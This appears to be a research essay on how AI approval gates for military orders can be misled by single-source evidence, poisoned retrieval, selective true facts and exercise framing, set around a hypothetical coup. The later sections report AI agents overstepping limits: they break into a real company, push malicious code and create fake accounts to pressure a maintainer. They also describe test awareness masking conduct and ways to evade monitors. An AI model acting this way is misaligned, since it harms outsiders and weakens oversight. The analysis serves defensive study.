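A platform that feeds AI models can easily make one source look like many. Software can summarise a guard's radio call, translate the summary, attach a threat score to it and send all three to the approving models, which then have three documents that all derive from one guard's report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) analyses the general problem. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant creates many false identities to gain influence. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the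 question to what earlier reports already contain. This can be true even if the report has a new author, new wording and a new argument, and even if nobody meant to deceive.

To make this precise, Bara uses mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let Θ (theta) be the true state of affairs, *E* the evidence root and *Y* any collection of reports that people or models produce from *E* alone. Then

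I(Θ; *Y*) ≤ I(Θ; *E*)

The reports together cannot contain more information about the truth than their evidence root does. This follows from a standard result called the data-processing inequality. In the parliament's case, if the faction would show the same footage whether or not there was an attack, then the footage contains no information about whether there was one (I(Θ; *E*) = 0), and neither does any summary, threat assessment or verdict derived only from it.

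Besides the footage, a language model has knowledge from its training, which Bara treats as a possible further source of evidence. That knowledge might include what the hall in the footage looks like and that it is in another country, or that the parliament does not sit in August. The bound does not rule out catching the error this way, because it covers only what a model can infer from the footage.

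#### Two identical pairs of reports

If the state knew which reports shared a source, it could discount them, but Bara proves that nobody can work this out reliably from the reports alone. If a question has two equally likely answers and a report is right 70% of the time, confidence in its answer should be 0.70. A second report that agrees should leave confidence at 0.70 if it is a copy, but raise it to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845, if it is independent and equally accurate.

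The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so has to pick one level of confidence for both. Whatever the reader picks will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the cases, since that is half the gap between 0.70 and 0.845. Knowing each report's exact accuracy does not help. The gap grows with more reports. Five copies still justify 0.70, but five independent reports would justify about 0.986.

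A long record of votes can show signs of a common influence that a single vote cannot. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent members of equal skill would split. Three independent models that each wrongly approve 5% of baseless orders would disagree on about 14% of them. If the models almost never disagreed over thousands of cases, and neither easy cases nor unequal skill explained it, the state would have reason to suspect a common influence. This comparison could expose a lasting dependence, such as similar training, but a faction that falsifies the feed for only one order would barely change the record.

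#### How much a second reading is worth

Several reports from one source can provide more evidence than a single report. Suppose several analysts estimate the size of a crowd from the same aerial photograph. Trees hide some of the people, and each analyst also miscounts a little. Averaging the estimates reduces the error from miscounting, but not the error from the hidden people, which all the estimates share.

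Bara writes the photograph's error variance as σ² and each analyst's as ν². For *m* analysts who miscount independently, the precision of the combined estimate, which is the inverse of its variance, is 1 / (σ² + ν²/*m*). It rises with *m* towards a limit of 1/σ². If both variances equal 1, one analyst gives a precision of 0.5, four give 0.8 and 32 give 0.97, and adding more analysts can never raise it above 1. If each of the 32 analysts had a separate photograph, and the photographs' errors were independent, the precision would be 16.

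The ceiling is lower still if the analysts tend to miscount in the same way, as copies of one AI model might. When their counting errors have correlation γ (gamma), the ceiling drops to 1 / (σ² + γν²). Bara's result, expressed as an effective number of reports, is the same formula that Hossain and colleagues apply to the errors of AI judges, but here the correlation comes partly from the source and partly from the analysts.

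### One memo, thirty-two reports

Bara tested these predictions with over 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to do some arithmetic. Each memo's figures also differed from the company's "true" revenue by a random amount, so the experiment included errors in the source as well as errors in reading it.

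For each of 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 reports on the same memo into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. When the method treated every report as a separate observation, the intervals contained the true figure 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because the extra reports made the intervals much narrower without making the estimates much better. A method that accounted for the shared memo produced intervals that contained the true figure between 85% and 94% of the time.

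Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, the naive method's coverage was 40.0%, compared with 86.0% for the method that tracked sources. When each report had its own memo, both methods reached 92.7%. The shared source had made the naive method overconfident, and having many reports caused no problem when each had a separate source.

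Rereading the same memo helped even less than the simple theory predicted. If the model's reading errors had been independent, averaging 32 reports should have cut the error variance by about 65%, but it fell by 18%. Bara used 100 companies kept apart from the main test to estimate the correlation between these errors at 0.72. A method that allowed for this correlation restored coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. The 32 reports contained about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, according to Bara's formula and these estimates. Bara calls this correction exploratory because the decision to test it came after the simpler model failed.

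The experiment used only one small model, one kind of synthetic memo and a task with a numerical answer instead of a yes or no. The 0.72 comes from one model rereading a memo, and models from different developers might make less similar mistakes. The memos' errors were random in size and direction, so each memo still contained real information about its company. Nobody designed them to lead the model to a particular conclusion. The result is good evidence that treating copies as separate sources can cause extreme overconfidence, but it doesn't show how often forgeries mislead models. Measuring that would require experiments with deliberately false evidence.

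### Counting evidence roots instead of reports

An obvious defence is to count similar reports as one. Bara tested a tool of this kind, which converts each report's written reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups reports whose numbers are close. Each of 200 invented companies had four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four. Independently of the number of memos, Bara replaced the reasoning with standard text in either similar or differing styles.

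The tool should have found more groups when there were more memos. Going from one memo to four changed the average number of groups by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero, while a different writing style changed it by 1.4. Bara also tried every similarity threshold that would have changed a grouping. At each one, the tool either merged at least 84.6% of the report pairs that had different sources or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs that had the same source.

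Bara describes this as an artificial stress test, and its design made a poor result for memos almost inevitable. The replacement text did not depend on what each report said, so it could hardly contain traces of the memo behind it. Ordinary reports may keep such traces, for example a repeated typing error or an odd turn of phrase, and a tool that looked for them might do better. But a faction could easily recreate the conditions of the test by having a language model rewrite one false report in several styles. A similarity filter could also make the opposite mistake and count honest witnesses as one, because three guards who really saw the same gunmen may send nearly identical messages.

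It would therefore be better if the state recorded each report's lineage when the report is made and the gate counted evidence roots. In the parliament case, the gate now counts three approvals. If it counted evidence roots, it would count one, no matter how many models voted or how many documents each model read.

Even an accurate count of roots has limits, some of which Bara describes. Different roots are not always independent, since two cameras with separate records may both fail in the same fog. People who gain from appearing independent have a reason to hide or falsify lineage. A faction that controls three cameras can also supply three false roots, each with a flawless lineage record.

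## What happens when models from different developers read the same false evidence?

Bara's memos were wrong only by chance, and one small model read them all. Two experiments from 2026 are closer to the parliament example. In July, researchers reported giving deliberately false documents to a panel of models from three developers. In September, another group had pairs of models check proposed actions against records that were sometimes out of date, and compared how much it helped to add a second model or a second source.

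### Three models and five documents

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and passes the best matches to a language model along with a question. These two steps correspond to the retrieval and prompt stages in the parliament example. The attacker in the study can add documents to the store but cannot alter the models or the search software.

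The researchers chose Claude, Mistral Small (from the French company Mistral) and Llama 3.2 (from Meta) for the panel because three companies had trained them separately. They used 100 factual questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer the attacker wanted, and five short passages that a language model had written to support the wrong answer. In one set of passages, the Titanic sank in the Pacific, and in another, Paris was the capital of the Habsburg empire.

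All three models read the same five documents, of which between zero and five were false. The panel's answer was the one with the most votes. "Agreement" in the table is the average share of the vote behind that answer, with some models' votes counting for more, so 1 would mean the models never disagreed. When they disagreed too much, the system dropped the documents with the lowest trust scores and asked the models once more. The last column shows the number of questions on which this step removed a true document.

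| False documents out of five | Panel gave the attacker's answer | Agreement | Questions on which the system dropped a true document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

When every document was true, the panel still gave the attacker's answer to 2 of the 100 questions, which is its ordinary error rate. Two false documents, still a minority, raised the figure to 42%, and five raised it to 99%. Most of these facts were very probably in the models' training data, but with five false documents, that knowledge kept the panel from giving the attacker's answer on only one question. This is partly by design, since people build such systems to rely on the documents they are given rather than on what the models learned in training.

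Agreement fell when the models read a mixture of true and false documents, then recovered when all five documents were false. The mixed documents contradicted one another, and the models resolved the contradiction in different ways. One may have chosen the most frequent claim, and another the claim that fitted what it had learned in training. The five false documents all supported the same answer, so there was no contradiction to resolve. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that agreement measured how consistent the documents were with one another. Agreement stayed slightly below 1 even with true documents because the models sometimes phrased the same fact differently.

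Mohanty and colleagues also describe agreement as "anti-correlated" with correctness, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. Between zero and four false documents, agreement mostly fell as the answers got worse, so a low score gave some warning. But agreement was 0.94 when almost no attacks succeeded and 0.96 when almost all did. An overseer who saw only the agreement score could not have told those two situations apart.

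The panel could accept an answer with two votes out of three, so it sometimes missed the right one. On several questions Claude answered correctly, or pointed out that the documents contradicted each other, and the two smaller models outvoted it by repeating the false claim. When the researchers gave Claude's vote more weight, these splits led to a second round of voting, but the final answers did not change.

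A concurrence requirement would have handled those questions better, because one objection is enough to stop an order. When three or four documents were false, the average agreement of 0.84 suggests that at least one model dissented on roughly a third to a half of the questions. The requirement would have helped much less when all five were false, because the models rarely dissented.

The row of the table that fits the parliament example depends on where the faction intervenes. If the faction adds one forged report to a database that also holds genuine ones, the models may see both and disagree. If it writes the summary and the models receive nothing else, everything they read is false and the bottom row applies. A unanimity rule therefore gives a faction a reason to take over the whole input instead of adding to it.

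Comparing the documents with one another did not solve the problem. The system gave a document a higher trust score for sharing vocabulary with the rest of the set, and false documents about a single claim share a lot of vocabulary. On these questions, the scores began to favour false documents when they made up about 21% of the set, rather than the half that the researchers had expected. The thresholds on two other collections were 25% and 56%, and the researchers could not find a formula that predicted the threshold.

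Mohanty and colleagues also ran the whole system on a store of 2.68 million passages, with five false documents for each question that had passed the first screening step. The full system, with its trust scores and three-model panel, gave no better protection than a single model that read the search results. The single model gave the attacker's answer 56% of the time, and the full system gave it 62%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 86% and 85%. The researchers partly blame the second round of voting, which they say threw out the remaining true document. The table fits that explanation poorly, because the system never dropped a true document when three or more of the five were false.

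Each row of the table comes from a single run of 100 questions, so small differences such as 0.92 against 0.90 may be chance, but chance cannot explain a rise from 2% to 99%. The make-up of the panel is a more serious limitation, because the panel was the same throughout and included Llama 3.2, which has three billion parameters and is very small by current standards. Answering a trivia question from documents also differs from deciding whether documents justify the use of force.

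### A second model or a second source

Mohanty and colleagues varied the evidence but always used the same three models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the models and the sources separately. A commit gate checks an AI agent's proposed change to a computer system before the change takes effect. In one of their examples, an agent proposes to alter the structure of a database, which requires someone's approval. That person has withdrawn the approval, but an old copy of the records still shows it. Two models that read the old copy may both allow the change.

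The researchers wrote 48 kinds of task, such as restarting jobs and changing access rights, and built 2,880 scenarios from them with different faults in the data. They kept some tasks back for the final test, in which agents made 849 unsafe proposals. Each proposal needed approval from two verifier calls, a small-scale version of a concurrence requirement. The first call always used Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gave it a copy of the records from the same upstream source as the agent's data. The second call used either Qwen again or Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with either the same copy or an independently maintained one that was sometimes out of date.

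The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both verifiers approved.

| Fault in the data | Same model, same source | Two models, same source | Same model, two sources | Two models, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own reading out of date | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Shared source out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Update only partly complete | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
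| Unclear whether an earlier change took effect | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All faults together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Across all faults, adding a second model lowered false approvals by about 11 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 22), and adding a second source lowered them by about 41 (33 to 48). The intervals are wide, but they do not overlap.

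Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple rule-based checkers designed to make independent mistakes. Two different checkers still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when both read the shared source, compared with 22.8% when one of them read the second source. Dietrich and List's model of juries would predict this result.

A second source protects the gate only if whatever corrupted the shared source hasn't corrupted it too. The second source helped most when the shared one was out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read the shared source, and 7.3% when one read the second source. When every source was degraded, two models with two sources still approved 41.4%. Giving Qwen a second degraded source only reduced false approvals from 87.4% to 80.5%.

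Part of the second model's apparent benefit came from a general tendency to reject proposals, whether safe or unsafe. When reading the independent copy, Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of safe proposals, while Qwen rejected 26.5%. Across safe and unsafe proposals, two models with two sources carried out unsafe actions 10.1% of the time and safely completed 27.5% of the tasks. Qwen alone with the same two sources carried out unsafe actions 14.7% of the time but safely completed 45.3% of the tasks. A state that adopted the stricter pair would act on fewer false alarms, but it would also fail to respond to real attacks more often.

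The advantage of a second source disappeared in another test, on questions about companies' financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer it was given. Qwen approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one from an independent source. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a second source helps only if the verifier is competent enough to use it. That seems right, and it means their main result may hold only for tasks that a small model can follow.

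A trial on a working database gave weaker support. Two models that read a shared copy allowed unsafe changes in 9.3% of 216 runs, compared with 5.6% when one of them read an independent source, a difference that could be due to chance. In 36 of those runs, another program changed the data after the models had read it but before the action took place. Both arrangements allowed the same 12 unsafe changes in these runs, because even the independent reading came before the data changed.

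All the faults in this study were accidental, and the independent copy went out of date at random. A faction that knew the gate relied on that copy would try to falsify it too. The row in which every source is degraded is therefore a better approximation of an attack on both sources than the row in which only the shared source is out of date. Even that row may understate the harm, since old records are not designed to persuade anyone.

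### How far the results apply to frontier models

Neither experiment used a panel of only frontier models, the most capable ones available, so the percentages don't reliably show how a state's approving models would perform. Stronger models would probably do better with partly false evidence. Claude noticed some contradictions that the smaller models missed or ignored, and three models as capable as Claude might have dissented more often. They would probably also make better use of a second source than Phi-4-mini did with the financial tables.

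Skill should help less when everything the models read comes from one false source. The five false documents agreed with one another, so they contained no contradiction to detect, and the panel could only have found the error by using outside knowledge. The models had plenty of this knowledge about the Titanic but hardly ever used it, and they would have much less about events at a parliament this morning.

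Both effects should therefore have the same direction in frontier models. If the models all read the same convincing false source, they will tend to agree on the wrong verdict, and an accurate second source will make that less likely. The size of either effect could be very different. A frontier model might reject a consistent set of documents that a three-billion-parameter model would accept, and neither study measured how often that happens.

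### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Chatbots from competing companies search many of the same web pages, and propagandists have tried to exploit this. The Pravda network spans 150 web domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, cites a French government finding that a Russian company in occupied Crimea maintains the network's sites. A story that appears on dozens of them may therefore trace back to one piece of evidence or to none.

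NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story in three styles, which produced 450 responses. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the responses, debunked them in 48%, and gave no clear answer in 18%. According to InfoRadar, all ten repeated at least one false story, and seven cited the network's own articles.

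NewsGuard's latest audit, run with the American broadcaster NPR in July 2026, gave better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the false story was true, such as by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with internet access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the one about the monastery. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links.

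The two audits used different stories, questions and chatbots, so the apparent progress since 2025 may not be real. Chatbots have not improved steadily in NewsGuard's regular tests on false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated 18% of the claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was still above 28% in January 2026.

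How well a concurrence requirement works depends on how often several models accept the same false story, which these averages do not show. If three chatbots each failed on a quarter of the questions, all three would fail together on only 1.6% of them if their failures were independent, but on 25% if they always failed on the same questions. The experiments suggest that how often chatbots fail together depends on what they find when they search. NPR's results offer some support for this, because Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

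Meta AI's answer to another question shows how a false source can gain credibility by imitating a real one. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. NPR did not count this as a successful debunking, and a gate that receives only a model's verdict would miss such a caveat.

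### Deliberate seeding or missing information?

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network caused the false answers. NewsGuard attributes them to Russian propagandists who flood the web with false stories so that chatbots will pick them up, a tactic that some call "LLM grooming". *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) argues that the main cause is data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search turns up whatever else exists.

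Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025, repeating each from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the answers citing Pravda sites came from Copilot, and almost all the citations were in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

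The low rates are good evidence that ordinary users seldom met this propaganda at the time. The argument about causes is less convincing, because a propagandist who deliberately wrote about neglected topics would produce the same pattern of citations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and a Lawfare article describes how a story that has saturated fringe outlets can fill one. The two explanations are compatible. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more mistakes where doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

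Seeding can also work through training data, though the evidence for this is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, up from 37 a year earlier. If several developers train on the same false pages, models that look diverse will share a source even when the state sends them separate inputs. But a page in the archive does not always end up in a model. DFRLab got an older Llama model to reproduce an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but not articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It could not run the test properly on Pravda's articles because most of them are newer than the model. DFRLab concludes that the effect of such campaigns varies greatly and often depends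 on chance.

The dispute matters less for the parliament example, because a faction that controls the state's feed does not need to compete with honest sources. The chatbots in NPR's test could often find a correction because journalists or fact-checkers had already published one. Nobody will have published anything about an attack that supposedly began ten minutes ago, and even if someone had, models on a closed military network might not be able to read it. A sudden event inside a guarded building is a data void from the start, and the faction's report may be the only information available.

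## Can true facts or the wording of an order produce the same agreement?

A faction that forges a report risks a model detecting a contradiction or investigators later discovering the forgery. It could avoid much of that risk by selecting true reports that suggest an attack, or by wording the order so that the models find nothing wrong with it.

### Four true reports

Suppose four things really happen at the parliament on the morning of the vote. At eight o'clock, a guard reports a man with a rifle. At ten past, an alarm sounds at the east entrance because a cleaner has propped the door open. At quarter past, the mobile network fails in that part of the city. At twenty past, a camera shows members running down a corridor because a bell has called them to a committee. The faction's summary lists the four reports in order but omits the cleaner, the bell and the later police message about an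 arrest. The summary never mentions an attack, but a model may well infer one because it would explain all four reports.

A model that checked each line against the original recording would find no error, and an auditor would find no altered record. Counting evidence roots would not help much either, because the gate would count four genuine roots with complete lineages, even though none is an observation of an attack. The models share the same selection of facts, which is misleading although every fact in it is true.

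### Rumours built from true posts

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether selected true information can lead language models to believe rumours. They used 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six news events, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, an automated system chose true material about the same event and arranged it into a feed of short posts that suggested the rumour without presenting it as fact. The system also checked each post against its sources. A model read the feed and wrote its interpretation before seeing the rumour. It then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

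One feed placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model accepted that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In the Sydney feed, some posts mentioned hostages at the windows and another gave a count of 13 people. A model treated that count as the number of hostages.

The researchers tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Twelve of them accepted the unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, there were at least half of the runs in which the model rated its confidence in its own interpretation at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1 and then accepted the rumour.

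Hu and colleagues then tried two kinds of review. In the first, a rumour needed a majority of five verdicts, and acceptance ranged from 59.6% to 75.0% across the groups of models. In the second, another model acted as judge after reading the original feed and all five reports, and acceptance ranged from 57.7% to 69.5%. Rereading a misleading feed therefore corrected few errors. Each vote was among five runs of one model, so the results do not show how a panel of models from several developers would vote.

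The transfer between model families matters more for such a panel. The system built every feed with one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the feeds misled models from all four families. A faction might therefore be able to prepare one selection without knowing which models will judge it.

As with the chatbots, how often a mixed panel would agree depends on whether the same rumours fool all its members. A concurrence requirement would again do better than a majority vote. Of the six rumours Hu and colleagues describe in detail, all five runs accepted only three, while a majority of runs accepted five.

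The acceptance rates probably overstate the danger in some respects. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so some may have been true, and a model that already accepted a rumour could attribute that to the feed. The models also had to answer true or false and could not express uncertainty. Some posts came close to stating the rumour, such as one that said reports mentioned a conversion, in a feed meant to suggest that a gunman in Ottawa had converted to Islam. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are well behind today's best.

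On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full system's carefully constructed feeds achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for feeds that a model wrote from a single prompt. The researchers asked only two small models to reason step by step, and both accepted more rumours that way.

### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. For example, delayed flights and crowded terminals may suggest that an airport has closed, but an official closure notice would establish it. The monitor warns the model when a feed strongly promotes a claim and no post establishes it. It gave this warning for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of feeds that listed posts about the same events in the order they appeared.

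With the monitor, four models' decision accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from general caution, because the researchers also let the monitored models answer "uncertain" and counted that answer as a rejection. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have been right 66% of the time. In the version with fictional names, the monitored models were right 68.3% to 76.8% of the time.

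The monitor also has trouble with true claims that only a combination of posts can establish. Only 38.8% of the feeds that the researchers built to promote true claims contained a post that directly established the claim. A gate with this monitor might therefore delay the response to a real attack if the first reports were all indirect.

In the parliament case, the monitor should flag the four reports because none of them establishes an attack. The faction could get past the monitor by adding a false message from a guard who claims to see gunmen in the hall. But that would mean forging a record, which is the risk the faction was trying to avoid.

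### Three ways to word one order

The faction can also change how it describes the order. The three versions below would all put soldiers at the chamber's doors before the vote.

| Framing | Facts the order asserts | What the models would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful emergency | Gunmen are in the building, the head of state has declared an emergency, and the law lets troops close the parliament | Whether there are gunmen, whether the declaration exists, and whether the proper authority issued it |
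| Rescue | Members are in danger and have asked for help, and the troops will take them somewhere safe | Whether anyone asked for help, where the vehicles are going, and whether members may refuse to leave |
| Exercise | There is no attack, the parliament has agreed to a drill, and the order will move only simulated troops | Whether the parliament agreed, whether a vote is due, and whether the gate's output goes to a simulator or to armed units |

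A model that receives only the prompt can check whether the story is consistent, and its training may have covered the relevant law, but it cannot check any of the facts in the right-hand column.

The faction needs some evidence of danger for the first two framings, which present the act as justified, but not for the exercise framing, which presents it as having no real consequences. Camera footage of a quiet building would count against an emergency or a rescue but would be expected before a drill. The models could also mistake signs that the troops are real for realistic details of the exercise.

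The faction could make the exercise story almost true. It could run real drills through the gate for months, then connect the gate's output to armed units on the day of the vote. If the prompt used the same wording every time, no model could tell from it that anything had changed. Officers can tell human soldiers the same story, but a soldier who reaches the building can look around for signs that it isn't a drill.

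### A real company in a practice attack

A model can extend an exercise to a real target, as happened by accident at Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not complete the task on the intended target, so it found a real company with nearly the same name and broke into that company's systems.

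Hu and colleagues cite this incident as an example of the error they studied. Claude had two true facts, that the names matched and that it could reach the company from the exercise network, but it wrongly assumed on its own that the company was part of the exercise.

At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models' values. It revised that view in a later assessment, in which Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with different information added:

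- With nothing added, Claude acted against the company's systems in about 69% of replays.
- With a registration record showing that the business was real and years old, it did so in about 67%.
- With a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, it did so in about 23%, mostly by just reading data.
- With a note from the operator prohibiting access, it did so in none.

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because Claude already believed it. When the researchers asked, Claude said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. The false premise was about permission, and only information about permission changed what Claude did.

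An order to surround the parliament would appear to have permission. A message from the parliament's speaker saying that nobody had agreed to a drill would be the equivalent of the banner, but a faction that controlled the prompt would leave it out. The officials who send the order would have to provide the equivalent of the operator's note, and they may belong to the faction or believe its story.

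The wording of the question mattered too. When Anthropic asked in a follow-up who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live systems, Claude conceded every time that it did not. A gate could therefore include fixed questions about the source and limits of the authority, which the people sending the order cannot edit. This might expose an order that lacked real authority, but it would do less against a faction that had already forged a decree.

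*Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 study, also found that phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study appears in *Updates on AISI's work*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

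Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation to see whether better information would have stopped the attack. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes on its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

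Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

All seven models also sometimes gave unsound reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, some treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, although a real programmer using such an assistant might keep the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly unsound reasons for the opposite conclusion. Models from two developers therefore made mistakes in the same direction, which suggests that a concurrence requirement might not catch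 such mistakes.

These agents were many hours into a hacking task with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, whereas an approving model reads one prompt and answers a question. Mythos 5 was better at judging the attack when it answered questions than when it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long tasks. Anthropic's replays of another Mythos 5 incident are consistent with this. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

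A separate judge can still go wrong if it reads the agent's own account. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, a model that reviews another model's reasoning, would have missed that Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In a military gate, it would be safer to keep the requesting agent's reasoning out of the approving models' prompts.

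### Two kinds of test suspicion

A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated and that its actions will therefore harm nobody. An order framed as an exercise encourages this suspicion. The model may also suspect that researchers are testing its conduct, which generally makes it behave better.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be being tested, while newer Claude models considered this much more often.

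The newer Claude models also behaved better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the Claude models' improvement comes from better values and how much from better recognition of tests.

This kind of awareness appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

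A state would presumably test its approving models with staged coup orders before relying on them. If the models refuse because they detect the staging, the tests will make the gate look safer than it is. A real coup order that arrives through the usual software with ordinary paperwork may not raise the same suspicion.

*Claude's Constitution*, as cheema quotes it, offers a partial answer by telling Claude that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that always did so would judge an order to surround the parliament as an exercise as if the troops were armed, so the faction would gain nothing by calling it an exercise. The state would then need to run its drills through a separate gate with no connection to armed units.

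### Which refusals survive a false premise?

Well-trained models might refuse every order to send troops against a parliament, whatever the story, but that depends on their reason for refusing.

A model refuses **on the facts** when it thinks the order would be right if the report were true, but does not believe the report. This kind of refusal depends entirely on the evidence, so if every model reads the same convincing report of gunmen, they all lose their reason to refuse, as the panels that read only false documents mostly did.

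A model refuses **on principle** when it thinks the act is wrong even if everything in the prompt is true. Models should refuse an order to shoot unarmed legislators on principle, and an invented attack elsewhere in the building would not change that. Several models that refuse on principle also protect the state better than one does, because the faction would have to corrupt each of them or mislead each of them about the act itself.

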